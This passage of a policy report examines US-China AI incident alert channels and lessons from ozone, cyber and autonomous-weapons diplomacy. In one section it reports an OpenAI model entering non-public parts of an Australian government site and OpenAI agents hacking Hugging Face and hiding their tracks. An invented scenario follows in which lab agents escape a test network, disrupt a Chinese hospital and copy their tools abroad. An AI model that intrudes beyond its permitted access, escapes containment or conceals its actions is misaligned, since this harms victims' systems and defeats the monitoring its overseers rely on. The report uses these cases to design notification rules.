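Bessent's speech gave the fullest American description of the channel. As Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes it, either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". The word "its" doesn't settle who should send the alert in some common cases. If an American criminal runs a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers in Ohio and loses control of it, each government could say that the other should. Bessent has also suggested that the dialogue could produce protocols for uncontrollable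 agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Much else was still unknown in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public documents did not define a reportable incident or specify who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Each would need different people on the channel, with counter-intelligence officers handling the theft, network defenders the intrusion and central bankers the crash.

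According to Bessent, the leaders reached an oral understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting produced no published terms for the channel. Two days later, Taiwan's United Daily News (2026), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November and that preparations were still running through the trade mechanism. It said the channel was for "major" AI emergencies, a word that neither government used in its September text. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, the next obvious occasion for them to approve any terms their officials have settled.

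With the trade teams in charge, a trade quarrel could interrupt the alerts as well as the talks. A vice-premier who has just walked out of tariff talks might be as unavailable as China's defence minister was in 2023. Bessent and He could keep political control of the dialogue and hand the alerts to duty officers who work in shifts and have standing permission to reply.

### The Medicare case in Australia

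In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover the intrusion until August and told the Australian government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain.

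Going by the months alone, OpenAI took between one and three months to learn what had happened, and then between a day and nearly two months to tell Australia. In all, Australia waited at least two months and perhaps almost four. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI could contact its government without going through diplomats.

A duty to notify would have shortened only the second delay, because nobody can report an intrusion they have not noticed. Shortening the first requires better monitoring in the laboratory, which may be difficult if agents hide what they have done. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face and then, according to Channel 4 News, tried to cover their tracks. The victim may well notice before the laboratory does, as Sweden did in 1986, so a right to ask about a suspected incident is as important as a duty to report one.

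### Agents in a Chinese hospital network

Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asked Channel 4 News what would happen if the next incident involved an American agent hacking a Chinese website. The following case, including its times and deadlines, is invented and assumes that both governments act in good faith.

1. **Hour 0.** An American laboratory is testing agents on hacking tasks in a network that it believes is sealed. A badly configured server gives them a way out, and one reaches the network of a hospital group in Chengdu through an old remote-access program. No rule between governments is needed here, since preventing the escape is the laboratory's job.

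2. **Hour 9.** The hospital's booking system fails and technicians find accounts that nobody created. They disconnect the network, and ambulances go elsewhere. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. They cannot tell whether they are dealing with criminals, an American spy agency or a machine. *Rule needed:* China may send an urgent question, and Washington must reply within, say, six hours, even if it can only reply that it does not know yet.

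3. **Hour 12.** An engineer at the laboratory sees strange outgoing traffic and stops the test. The company's lawyers want to be certain before they tell anyone. *Rule needed, at home:* American law or a contract must oblige the company to tell the government as soon as it suspects that its agents have entered an outside network. Without this, the officials on the channel have nothing to send.

4. **Hour 15.** The government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Nobody has died, as far as it knows, and the patient records may be untouched. *Rule needed:* a threshold based on the target. If unauthorised entry into a hospital always counts, as Jiang's list of protected systems would suggest, nobody has to estimate the harm first.

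5. **Hour 16.** An American duty officer sends the alert. *Rule needed:* a standard form in both languages, giving the time of entry, the addresses of the servers, whether the agents are still running and whom to ring. The form should have a box for facts that are still uncertain.

6. **Hour 17.** It is the middle of the night in Beijing. The Chinese duty officer is reluctant to reply, because a reply might look like acceptance of the American story. *Rule needed:* the officer must acknowledge the alert within an hour, and the acknowledgement means only that it has arrived. The officer must also forward it to the security services and the armed forces, since they are the ones who might retaliate.

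7. **Hour 20.** China asks for proof. *Rule needed:* a minimum list of evidence. The laboratory could supply the times of each connection and the names of the accounts its agents created, which investigators can compare with the hospital's own records. A match would show that the laboratory's agents were responsible, though not that they had escaped by accident.

8. **Hour 26.** The laboratory finds that one agent copied its tools to a server in Singapore, where they are still running. American cyber specialists offer to enter the hospital's network and remove the rest. To Chinese defenders, the rescuers would look exactly like a second attack. *Rule needed:* the sender must shut down everything on its side and may not enter the victim's network without written consent. For 72 hours neither government retaliates, but the victim may block traffic and disconnect machines as it likes.

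9. **Day 3.** Chinese newspapers learn of the attack. *Rule needed:* each government shows the other its first public statement before releasing it, without having to agree on the text.

10. **Day 30.** The laboratory explains how the agents escaped and what it has changed, and the two governments discuss compensation. *Rule needed:* a deadline for the written explanation and a yearly meeting, like the navies', at which technical staff go through the past year's cases.

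The public texts of September provide the line that carries the messages in steps 2 and 5, but none of the rules. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction. According to EconoTimes, he also warned that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

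The example also assumes that the laboratory notices the incident quickly. If it took as long as OpenAI did in Australia, China would know about the disrupted hospital and the server address in Virginia for weeks before any alert arrived. The question in step 2 would then be the only way to involve Washington early, and it would work only if American officials could quickly find out which companies had agents running on the servers at that address.

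### Secrets and false alerts

A rival that receives an alert learns that a laboratory has agents able to break into a certain kind of network, and that the laboratory failed to contain them. A detailed alert might also reveal how the laboratory monitors its models. If the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, explaining it could give Chinese intelligence a new way into American networks.

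But a victim often has part of that information already, because the intruder left traces on its computers. The alert mainly adds the name of the country responsible. The form in the hospital case requires addresses and times, but no description of the model, its training or the instructions it received. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting this way, with limited, non-sensitive technical details, although he expects distrust to make even that hard.

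The software flaw is the most difficult item. Instead of describing it in the alert, the laboratory could report it to the program's maker, which could then send a fix to every customer. China would still learn of the flaw fairly soon if the maker sold the program there, because Chinese rules have required suppliers since 2021 to report such flaws to the industry ministry within two days. American officials would have to decide whether keeping the flaw secret for a short time is worth leaving hospitals everywhere open to the same attack.

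The builders of the 1963 hotline had a similar problem, because the line needed encryption but neither government wanted to show the other its cipher machines. They bought commercial machines from Norway and used random key tapes, each only once. This method revealed nothing about how either country protected its other messages.

A stronger objection is that a government could attack a rival's network on purpose and then send an alert blaming runaway agents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Channel 4 News that where trust is low, people would not know whether something had gone wrong with a model or somebody had acted deliberately. Technical evidence does not settle this, because an intelligence officer could start the same agents from the same laboratory and leave the same records as an accident would.

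Governments can already pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident without a channel, but an official category of accident might make the lie more tempting. The rules can discourage this, because a government that sends an alert admits that the intrusion came from its territory, has to stop it, owes an explanation and may have to pay. If the "accident" happens again after the promised repair, the victim has good grounds to treat it as deliberate. The 72-hour pause could help an attacker who wanted time, so it must leave the victim free to defend its networks.

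To make a laboratory disclose what it was testing, China could also falsely claim that American agents had entered a hospital. Washington could reasonably insist on seeing some of the hospital's records before asking the laboratory for anything.

None of this requires either government to take the other's word. In June 1967, Soviet ships were following the American fleet in the Mediterranean, so Moscow could compare Johnson's message about the aircraft with what its own sailors saw.

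## Building agreement among many states

The AI alert channel of September 2026 connects two governments, but an escaped AI agent could reach computers in almost any country. Separate two-country agreements could not cover them all, because the 193 UN members form 18,528 pairs. Governments that want a rule to apply widely therefore negotiate one text together.

### How a conference produces one text

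Delegates who each bring their own draft to a large conference can spend months arguing over which one to use. A chair can avoid this by writing a single negotiating text. Delegations propose changes to it, and the chair issues a new version after each round. No government has to accept anything until the end, so a delegation can help improve a paragraph it may later reject. This gives the chair influence, because the chair's wording stays unless a delegation persuades others to change it.

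Much of the bargaining takes place in small groups. The chair invites the countries whose absence would make the agreement pointless, and usually a few others that the rest of the conference trusts. Regional blocs also shorten the talks, since one delegate can speak for a dozen governments. But a bloc that has spent weeks agreeing on a position will struggle to change it halfway through a meeting.

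At the UN General Assembly, a government that drafts a resolution looks for co-sponsors, countries that put their names to the text before the Assembly decides on it. A long list of co-sponsors discourages opponents, and a country with doubts can ask for changes in return for adding its name.

A treaty can also set different obligations for different parties, for example by giving poor countries more time to comply than rich ones. This can bring in governments that would refuse identical terms, but with every exception the treaty addresses less of the problem.

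### The ozone talks

Negotiators used most of these techniques to produce the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986.

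The case for limits still rested on unproven theories, according to the US Senate testimony of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the hole did not fit the models, and most researchers thought it was an anomaly that might have natural causes.

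The governments did have a common body of data. About 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year on a joint assessment, which filled nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, because opponents could easily have attacked an exaggeration. Unlike the governments in the test-ban talks of 1958, the negotiators expected the estimates to change and planned regular reviews.

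The United States initially wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, according to a White House paper in the Reagan Library (2024), while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed any cut. Benedick blames the influence of European chemical companies, whose executives sometimes sat on official delegations. His team once came across a European Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. American companies had accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986. They had less to lose because they were closer to having substitutes to sell.

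### Half the CFCs by 1999

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), took over the hardest part of the talks in Geneva in April 1987. He brought together only the heads of delegation from the United States, Canada, Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain, Denmark, Belgium and the European Commission. The result was a chairman's draft, which Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, described to his superiors at the State Department. It proposed a freeze in 1990, a 20 per cent cut in 1992 and a further 30 per cent cut later. For the last step Tolba offered two versions:

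- The cut would happen in 1994 if a majority of the parties voted for it.
- The cut would happen in 1996 unless two thirds of the parties voted against it.

The first version favours opponents of the cut because supporters have to win a vote, while the second favours supporters because the cut goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it. The second also gives companies a better reason to invest in substitutes, because they know the market for the existing product will probably shrink.

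No delegation formally accepted the draft. Some, including Canada and the Nordic countries, thought it might be too weak, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong. But Negroponte reported general agreement that the final protocol would probably look much like it. Lawyers then combined it with the rest of the treaty. The seventh revision, which UNEP (1987) circulated in July, included the results of informal talks held in Brussels and Geneva only days earlier.

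Governments also disagreed about what to limit. The Europeans wanted a limit on production, and most others wanted one on consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made, so it could have cut production by that much and still supplied all its own customers, while customers abroad lost their supply.

Robert Reinstein, an American trade official on the delegation, told ADST how he and a friend from the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner and too much beer. Under it, the treaty would limit both production and consumption, and let countries shift production between factories so that companies could close plants one at a time. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so. Both then told the meeting that the idea was interesting and that they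 would take it home.

In Washington, the Interior Department and the White House budget office were among those trying to stop the second cut. The papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) include a study by the president's economic advisers, who had begun as sceptics. They estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost. The second cut, of a further 30 per cent, would save another 78,700 lives, and they thought it was probably worth the money too. The State Department added that without a treaty, American courts would probably force the government to restrict CFCs at home while foreign competitors carried on. In June 1987 Reagan approved every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported.

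The final protocol froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989 and required cuts of 20 per cent from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The second cut came later than in either of Tolba's versions, but it was automatic. According to the original text, which LawReader reproduces, the parties could cancel it only by a two-thirds vote, and the countries in favour had to account for two thirds of consumption. Any group that used more than a third of the world's CFCs could therefore keep the cut in force.

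Each negotiator tends to emphasize his own part in the result. Benedick stresses science and a firm American position, Tolba his private talks with governments and companies, and Reinstein the compromise on counting. Reinstein also thinks that Benedick took the dispute with Europe personally and that the bad feeling carried over into the climate talks.

### Latecomers and outsiders

Most developing countries hardly used CFCs and saw no reason to join. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Tolba explains in UNEP's *Protecting our atmosphere for generations to come* (2012) that he first persuaded the industrial countries to give developing countries a ten-year delay if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. Nearly all of them qualified, which by his estimate took three quarters of the countries out of the argument.

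Countries with large populations could use large amounts of CFCs and still qualify for the delay. China had about 1.1 billion people and India about 800 million, so together they could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world consumed in 1986. The protocol could have failed if both had built CFC industries of that size.

The treaty's negotiators tried to prevent this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Reinstein gave the example of refrigerators made in South Korea. If South Korea did not join, its factories could keep using cheap CFCs and undersell competitors that had switched to more expensive substitutes. Delegates settled the terms in a crowded lunchtime meeting led by the United States and Finland. Parties would stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They would later draw up a list of products containing CFCs to restrict, and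 study whether to restrict goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. A country that stayed out could escape the restrictions by proving it had taken equivalent measures.

The threat was not enough for China and India, which held out for money. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help developing countries switch, and promised up to $80 million more if the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), the fund and the longer timetable were essential to overcoming their reluctance.

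The Soviet Union got a special exception. A paragraph in the protocol let a country include in its 1986 baseline the output of CFC factories it was already building, if national legislation had authorised them before 1987. The paragraph doesn't mention any country by name, but it suited the Soviet five-year plan.

### Limits that could tighten

About two weeks after the signing, scientists announced the worst seasonal loss of Antarctic ozone yet recorded. In March 1988 an international panel showed that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. These findings meant that halving CFC use would not be enough to protect the ozone layer.

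The negotiators had prepared for this by including two ways to change the treaty. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. Changing the percentage or date for a chemical already on the list required only an "adjustment", which the parties could make at a meeting. They had to seek consensus first but could vote if that failed. An adjustment bound every party, including those that had voted against it.

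The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. The 1992 limits took effect in September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90. Substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than governments had expected, partly because companies had learned from the original treaty that the market for CFCs would shrink.

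### What AI has in common with CFCs

GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to clear stakes, accessible substitutes and the small number of parties involved. AI comes closest to meeting the last condition, since the governments that matter most are few. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

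A treaty limiting AI training could also use a rule like the Montreal Protocol's to determine when it takes effect. The protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world CFC consumption. An AI treaty could measure computing power instead, but the fraction would have to be higher. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the power in the large AI computing clusters it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, the treaty could take effect with the United States and ten small countries but without China. A threshold above 85 per cent would require both the United States and China to ratify.

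The adjustment clause would also be useful, because the parties would have to keep lowering a cap on AI training as methods improved. But the US Senate would have to let a meeting of foreign governments tighten limits on American companies without its further approval. The Senate accepted this arrangement for refrigerants but might well reject it for AI.

A larger difference between AI and ozone is that AI researchers still disagree about which test results would show that a model is too dangerous to release. The ozone negotiators were uncertain too, but they agreed on what to measure, and the measurements settled their main dispute within a year of the signing. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, which could eventually provide a shared record like the one Benedick had.

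The lack of substitutes is an even greater difficulty. A company that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, but a company that gave up its most capable model would have nothing equivalent to offer. This matters much more for limits on what developers may build than for rules on use, since an air force that requires an officer to approve each strike still has its drones.

The protocol also restricted very little that armies cared about, except halons, which put out fires in aircraft cockpits. Reinstein recalled that the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to protect military uses of halons. In 1987 the parties agreed only to freeze halons from 1992, although they destroy ozone even more effectively than CFCs. If governments gave fire-extinguishing chemicals easier treatment for military reasons, they will probably ask for much larger exceptions for AI.

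Special terms for poorer countries would raise the question of whether China qualifies. It calls itself a developing country, and a limit per person would favour its 1.4 billion people, as the CFC limit did. But its AI developers are second only to America's, so Washington would never agree to give it ten extra years to comply. Trade restrictions would also be awkward to use against China. The obvious penalty for staying out of an AI treaty is losing access to advanced chips, but Washington already denies China the best ones, so the threat would work only if joining restored some of that access.

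### Two UN resolutions in 2024

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote. The United States drafted it, and 123 other countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). It encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI through measures such as testing systems before release, protecting people from discrimination and helping workers retrain. It also asks them to help poorer countries gain access to the technology.

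In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, again without a vote. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* says the resolution's main aim is to give developing countries an equal chance to benefit from AI. Beijing said more than 140 countries had co-sponsored it. The resolution also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. A Chinese diplomat could read that phrase as a criticism of export controls, but the United States could support the text because it mentions no particular measure.

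The American resolution covers only non-military AI. It creates no rules, international body or process for drafting a treaty, according to the American Society of International Law's article *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). The resolution therefore avoids most of what the two countries were arguing about.

A stricter-sounding passage in the American resolution, quoted by Silicon Republic, calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. Each government decides for itself whether its systems comply, so China could co-sponsor the resolution without giving up its surveillance cameras, because it does not accept that they violate anyone's rights.

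Developing countries make up most of the Assembly, and both Washington and Beijing needed their support, so both resolutions included promises of help with equipment and training. Neither required anyone to pay for it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had approved more than $2.8 billion for projects in developing countries by 2012.

### Coalitions on military AI

States have mostly negotiated over military AI in smaller, willing groups. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments without a large AI industry could help to lead. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States announced its own Political Declaration, which sets out principles for military AI such as human oversight. The table gives the number of countries that endorsed each text.

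| Text | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | 31 at the start of November 2023, 55 by early 2025 | Drafted it | Stayed out |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Stayed out |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | Stayed out | Stayed out |

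Russia endorsed none of them. Branka Marijan of the research institute Project Ploughshares, writing for C4ISRNET in 2023, noted that the organisers had not welcomed Russia in The Hague. She doubted that it would have signed even a voluntary text.

The Political Declaration gained 14 countries in the first half of November 2023, then only about ten more over the next 15 months. Washington wrote it alone and then looked for supporters, which kept the wording close to American policy but gave other governments little chance to change it. Marijan thought China would join only on its own terms, and observed that voluntary agreements are much easier to reach with allies than with rivals.

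In A Coruña, 85 countries attended and 35 signed. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, the signatories committed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Five months later, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries. India and Israel were also missing from the list.

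Some of the decline had little to do with the text. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. Camp and Bachman also noted in 2025 that the Trump administration had shown early signs of moving away from multilateral rules on AI.

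### Whether non-binding texts change conduct

Supporters argue that broad declarations establish what responsible governments do. In their view, officials then write the same principles into their own rules, and a government that ignores those principles has to explain itself. Critics reply that drafters attract signatures by leaving out every question on which governments disagree.

The critics can point to what the A Coruña text left out. An expert commission attached to REAIM made five main recommendations in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds that the text took up the two on legal principles and national policies but omitted the other three, which called for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and an international network of experts. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a separate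 2025 UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear systems.

Leaving out hard questions does not reliably win signatures. The Seoul text of 2024 included a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and more than 60 countries endorsed it. The 2026 text left out the subject, and fewer countries endorsed it. The nuclear sentence may have helped discourage China from endorsing the 2024 text, but that November Xi accepted a narrower version in private talks with Biden. As a rival, China probably cared more about the wording and who else was signing than about the subject itself.

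The best evidence that a weak text can lead to a strong one comes from the ozone talks. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required almost nothing, yet governments agreed on binding cuts thirty months later. But the convention had given them a schedule of meetings and a duty to share research, and companies were about to have substitutes to sell. REAIM has also led to further talks. The Netherlands and South Korea took its ideas to the General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025 and called for three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. This shows that REAIM has influenced diplomatic discussions, which is easier than changing how armies behave.

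There is much less evidence that these texts have changed what armies do. Neither Marijan nor RSIS gives an example of a government that cancelled a weapon or changed a procedure because of one of them. American practice can't show whether the texts have had an effect, because the Political Declaration largely repeated policies that the Pentagon already had. Stronger evidence would be a country that had no rules on military AI before it signed and then adopted some that followed the text.

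The number of signatures is also a poor measure of what a declaration covers. The Montreal Protocol counted consumption as well as countries, and by a similar count the A Coruña text would look much smaller. Its 45 supporters include neither of the two countries that lead in AI, and the three nuclear powers among them, Britain, France and Pakistan, together hold about 6 per cent of the world's warheads. But the supporters also include Ukraine, which uses drones in combat every day. If the 20 principles led Ukrainian commanders to change how they approve strikes, that would be better evidence for the supporters' case than more signatures.

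## Negotiating when one state can block the result

A government that dislikes a REAIM declaration can decline to sign it while the others go ahead, but under the consensus rule it can block a text for everyone by objecting. UN talks on hacking and on autonomous weapons have both used this rule for more than a decade, with American, Russian and Chinese diplomats taking part. The talks on hacking have produced eleven norms and a permanent forum, and the weapons talks are due to produce an instrument by 2028.

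### How the rule works

Joining a consensus requires less of a government than voting in favour. The chair reads out a proposal, asks whether anyone objects and declares it adopted if nobody does. A delegation that dislikes the proposal can stay silent and later state how it interprets the text. Its diplomats only need word from their government that it can tolerate the result.

An expert group starts from a mandate, a sentence or two in which its parent body sets its task. The chair then keeps a single draft, with disputed words in square brackets. The UN's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked this way. Its *Rolling text* of December 2025 opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state that conceded one paragraph could therefore withdraw that concession if it lost another.

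One state can also hold up the procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) unless the other states restricted what observers could do. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how the delegates met informally instead. Delegates skipped the general debate at the 2025 meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

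If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. In practice the odds are usually better, because few governments want to be the only objector. They get much worse once a major power objects, because smaller governments with the same doubts can then keep quiet and let it take the blame.

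Major powers accept the consensus rule because nobody can outvote them, so they can send experts and argue over details without risking an obligation they don't want. Smaller states get the major powers to attend, and any text that is adopted is one those powers have at least tolerated. India and Japan praised the CCW for this reason at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

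### The cyber talks and what each government conceded

Russia first raised computer network security in the UN General Assembly in 1998 and later pressed for a treaty. American officials thought existing law was enough, and suspected that Russia wanted international approval for controlling what its citizens could read. The first UN expert group on the subject ended in 2005 without a report.

In 2013 experts from 15 countries, including the three rivals, agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers. This was a concession by Russia and China, since the case for a new treaty is weaker if existing law applies. The United States accepted a paragraph on state sovereignty, which Russia and China can cite to defend their control of the internet at home.

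Two years later a group of 20 countries wrote eleven voluntary norms. Four deal directly with attacks:

- A state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid.
- It should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts with computers.
- It should respond when another country asks for help against an attack on critical infrastructure.
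- It should not harm another country's computer emergency teams, or use its own team for attacks.

Under the other seven, states should cooperate on security, weigh the evidence before blaming anyone, help one another against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, keep supply chains secure and report software flaws.

Russia and China accepted the protection of infrastructure and emergency teams, which the United States had promoted. The United States accepted that governments should substantiate their accusations, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government. China did not want the report to name the law of armed conflict, because it thought this would treat cyberspace as a battlefield. The drafters listed four of that law's principles (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) without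 naming the law.

This ambiguity lasted two years. In June 2017 a larger group of 25 countries failed to agree on a report, mainly because the United States and its allies wanted to specify how self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict apply to hacking. Cuba objected publicly, and participants said Russia and China shared its view. Michele Markoff, the American expert, suggested that the objectors believed their states were free to act in cyberspace without limits.

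The two camps then set up rival groups. In December 2018 the General Assembly approved a Russian proposal for a group open to every UN member, by 119 votes to 46. It also approved an American proposal for another group of 25 experts, by 138 votes to 12. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 64 must have voted for both.

Both groups endorsed the same eleven norms in 2021, though they could have produced competing rules. Russia and China also sat in the American-sponsored group, where they accepted a sentence noting that international humanitarian law, which protects people in war, applies in armed conflict. The United States had voted against creating the open group but joined its consensus.

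A second open group met from 2021 to 2025 under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that at a late reading on 10 July 2025, 22 speakers were waiting to comment on a draft circulated the evening before, and Gafoor asked them to be "surgical". The group adopted its final report the next day. According to Digital Watch, a single permanent Global Mechanism would replace the temporary groups and hold its first organisational session by March 2026.

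Western governments had wanted the kind of forum France and Egypt had proposed, but accepted one closer to the Russian groups. After pressing its case for 27 years, Russia kept a possible treaty on the agenda but got no commitment to negotiate one. China had proposed rules on data security in 2020, but the list of norms stayed at eleven.

### Whether governments kept the cyber norms

Five months after experts finished the norms in 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017, days after the expert group failed to reach agreement, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, but Russia denies responsibility.

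In February 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American power, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, the hackers may not have broken the infrastructure norm, because it covers operations that intentionally cause damage, and gaining access does not cause damage by itself. The United States benefits from the same gap. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the US military had placed code inside Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied the report.

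The norms have had some diplomatic use. When the European Union complained in 2021 about hacking from Chinese territory, it could cite rules that China had accepted. Since 2024 governments have also had a UN directory of officials to call about a cyber incident. But the norms evidently did not protect Ukraine from Russia during the war. Nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and then dropped, so the norms' effect in peacetime is unknown.

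### From discussion to draft elements

The talks on autonomous weapons began more slowly. In 2013 the CCW's members asked a chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal expert group followed. In 2019 governments endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Each government still had to work out how the principles applied to a particular weapon.

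At one early session, Russia and the United States objected to listing human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. By September 2026, Russia was calling human control an important means of complying with the law, and the American delegate praised the group's new paragraphs on it. Years of talks had changed what both were willing to say, at least in a non-binding text.

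Those paragraphs came from a 2023 mandate in which governments told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech published by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva. The wording allowed Austria to treat the elements as the start of a treaty and the United States to treat them as the start of guidelines. Opening the last session in August 2026, he told delegates they had to deliver that mandate and "nothing more" (United Nations (2026)).

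Pressure for a treaty grew while the group worked. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the convention's membership.

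After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day as a consensus of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A Japanese newspaper report, Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), gives the fullest summary of the elements. The text describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. This description excludes cases where the attack's planner chooses the specific target and the time.

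The elements call on states to use such weapons under a responsible human command and to limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. People should be able to shut the weapon down where feasible, and states should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily. A commander who sent 500 drones to hunt for targets all day would at least have to limit where and for how long they hunted, but the elements don't specify how strict those limits must be.

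The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had mostly restated general law. The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but did not appear in the final text. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

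### The night "negotiate" became "elaborate"

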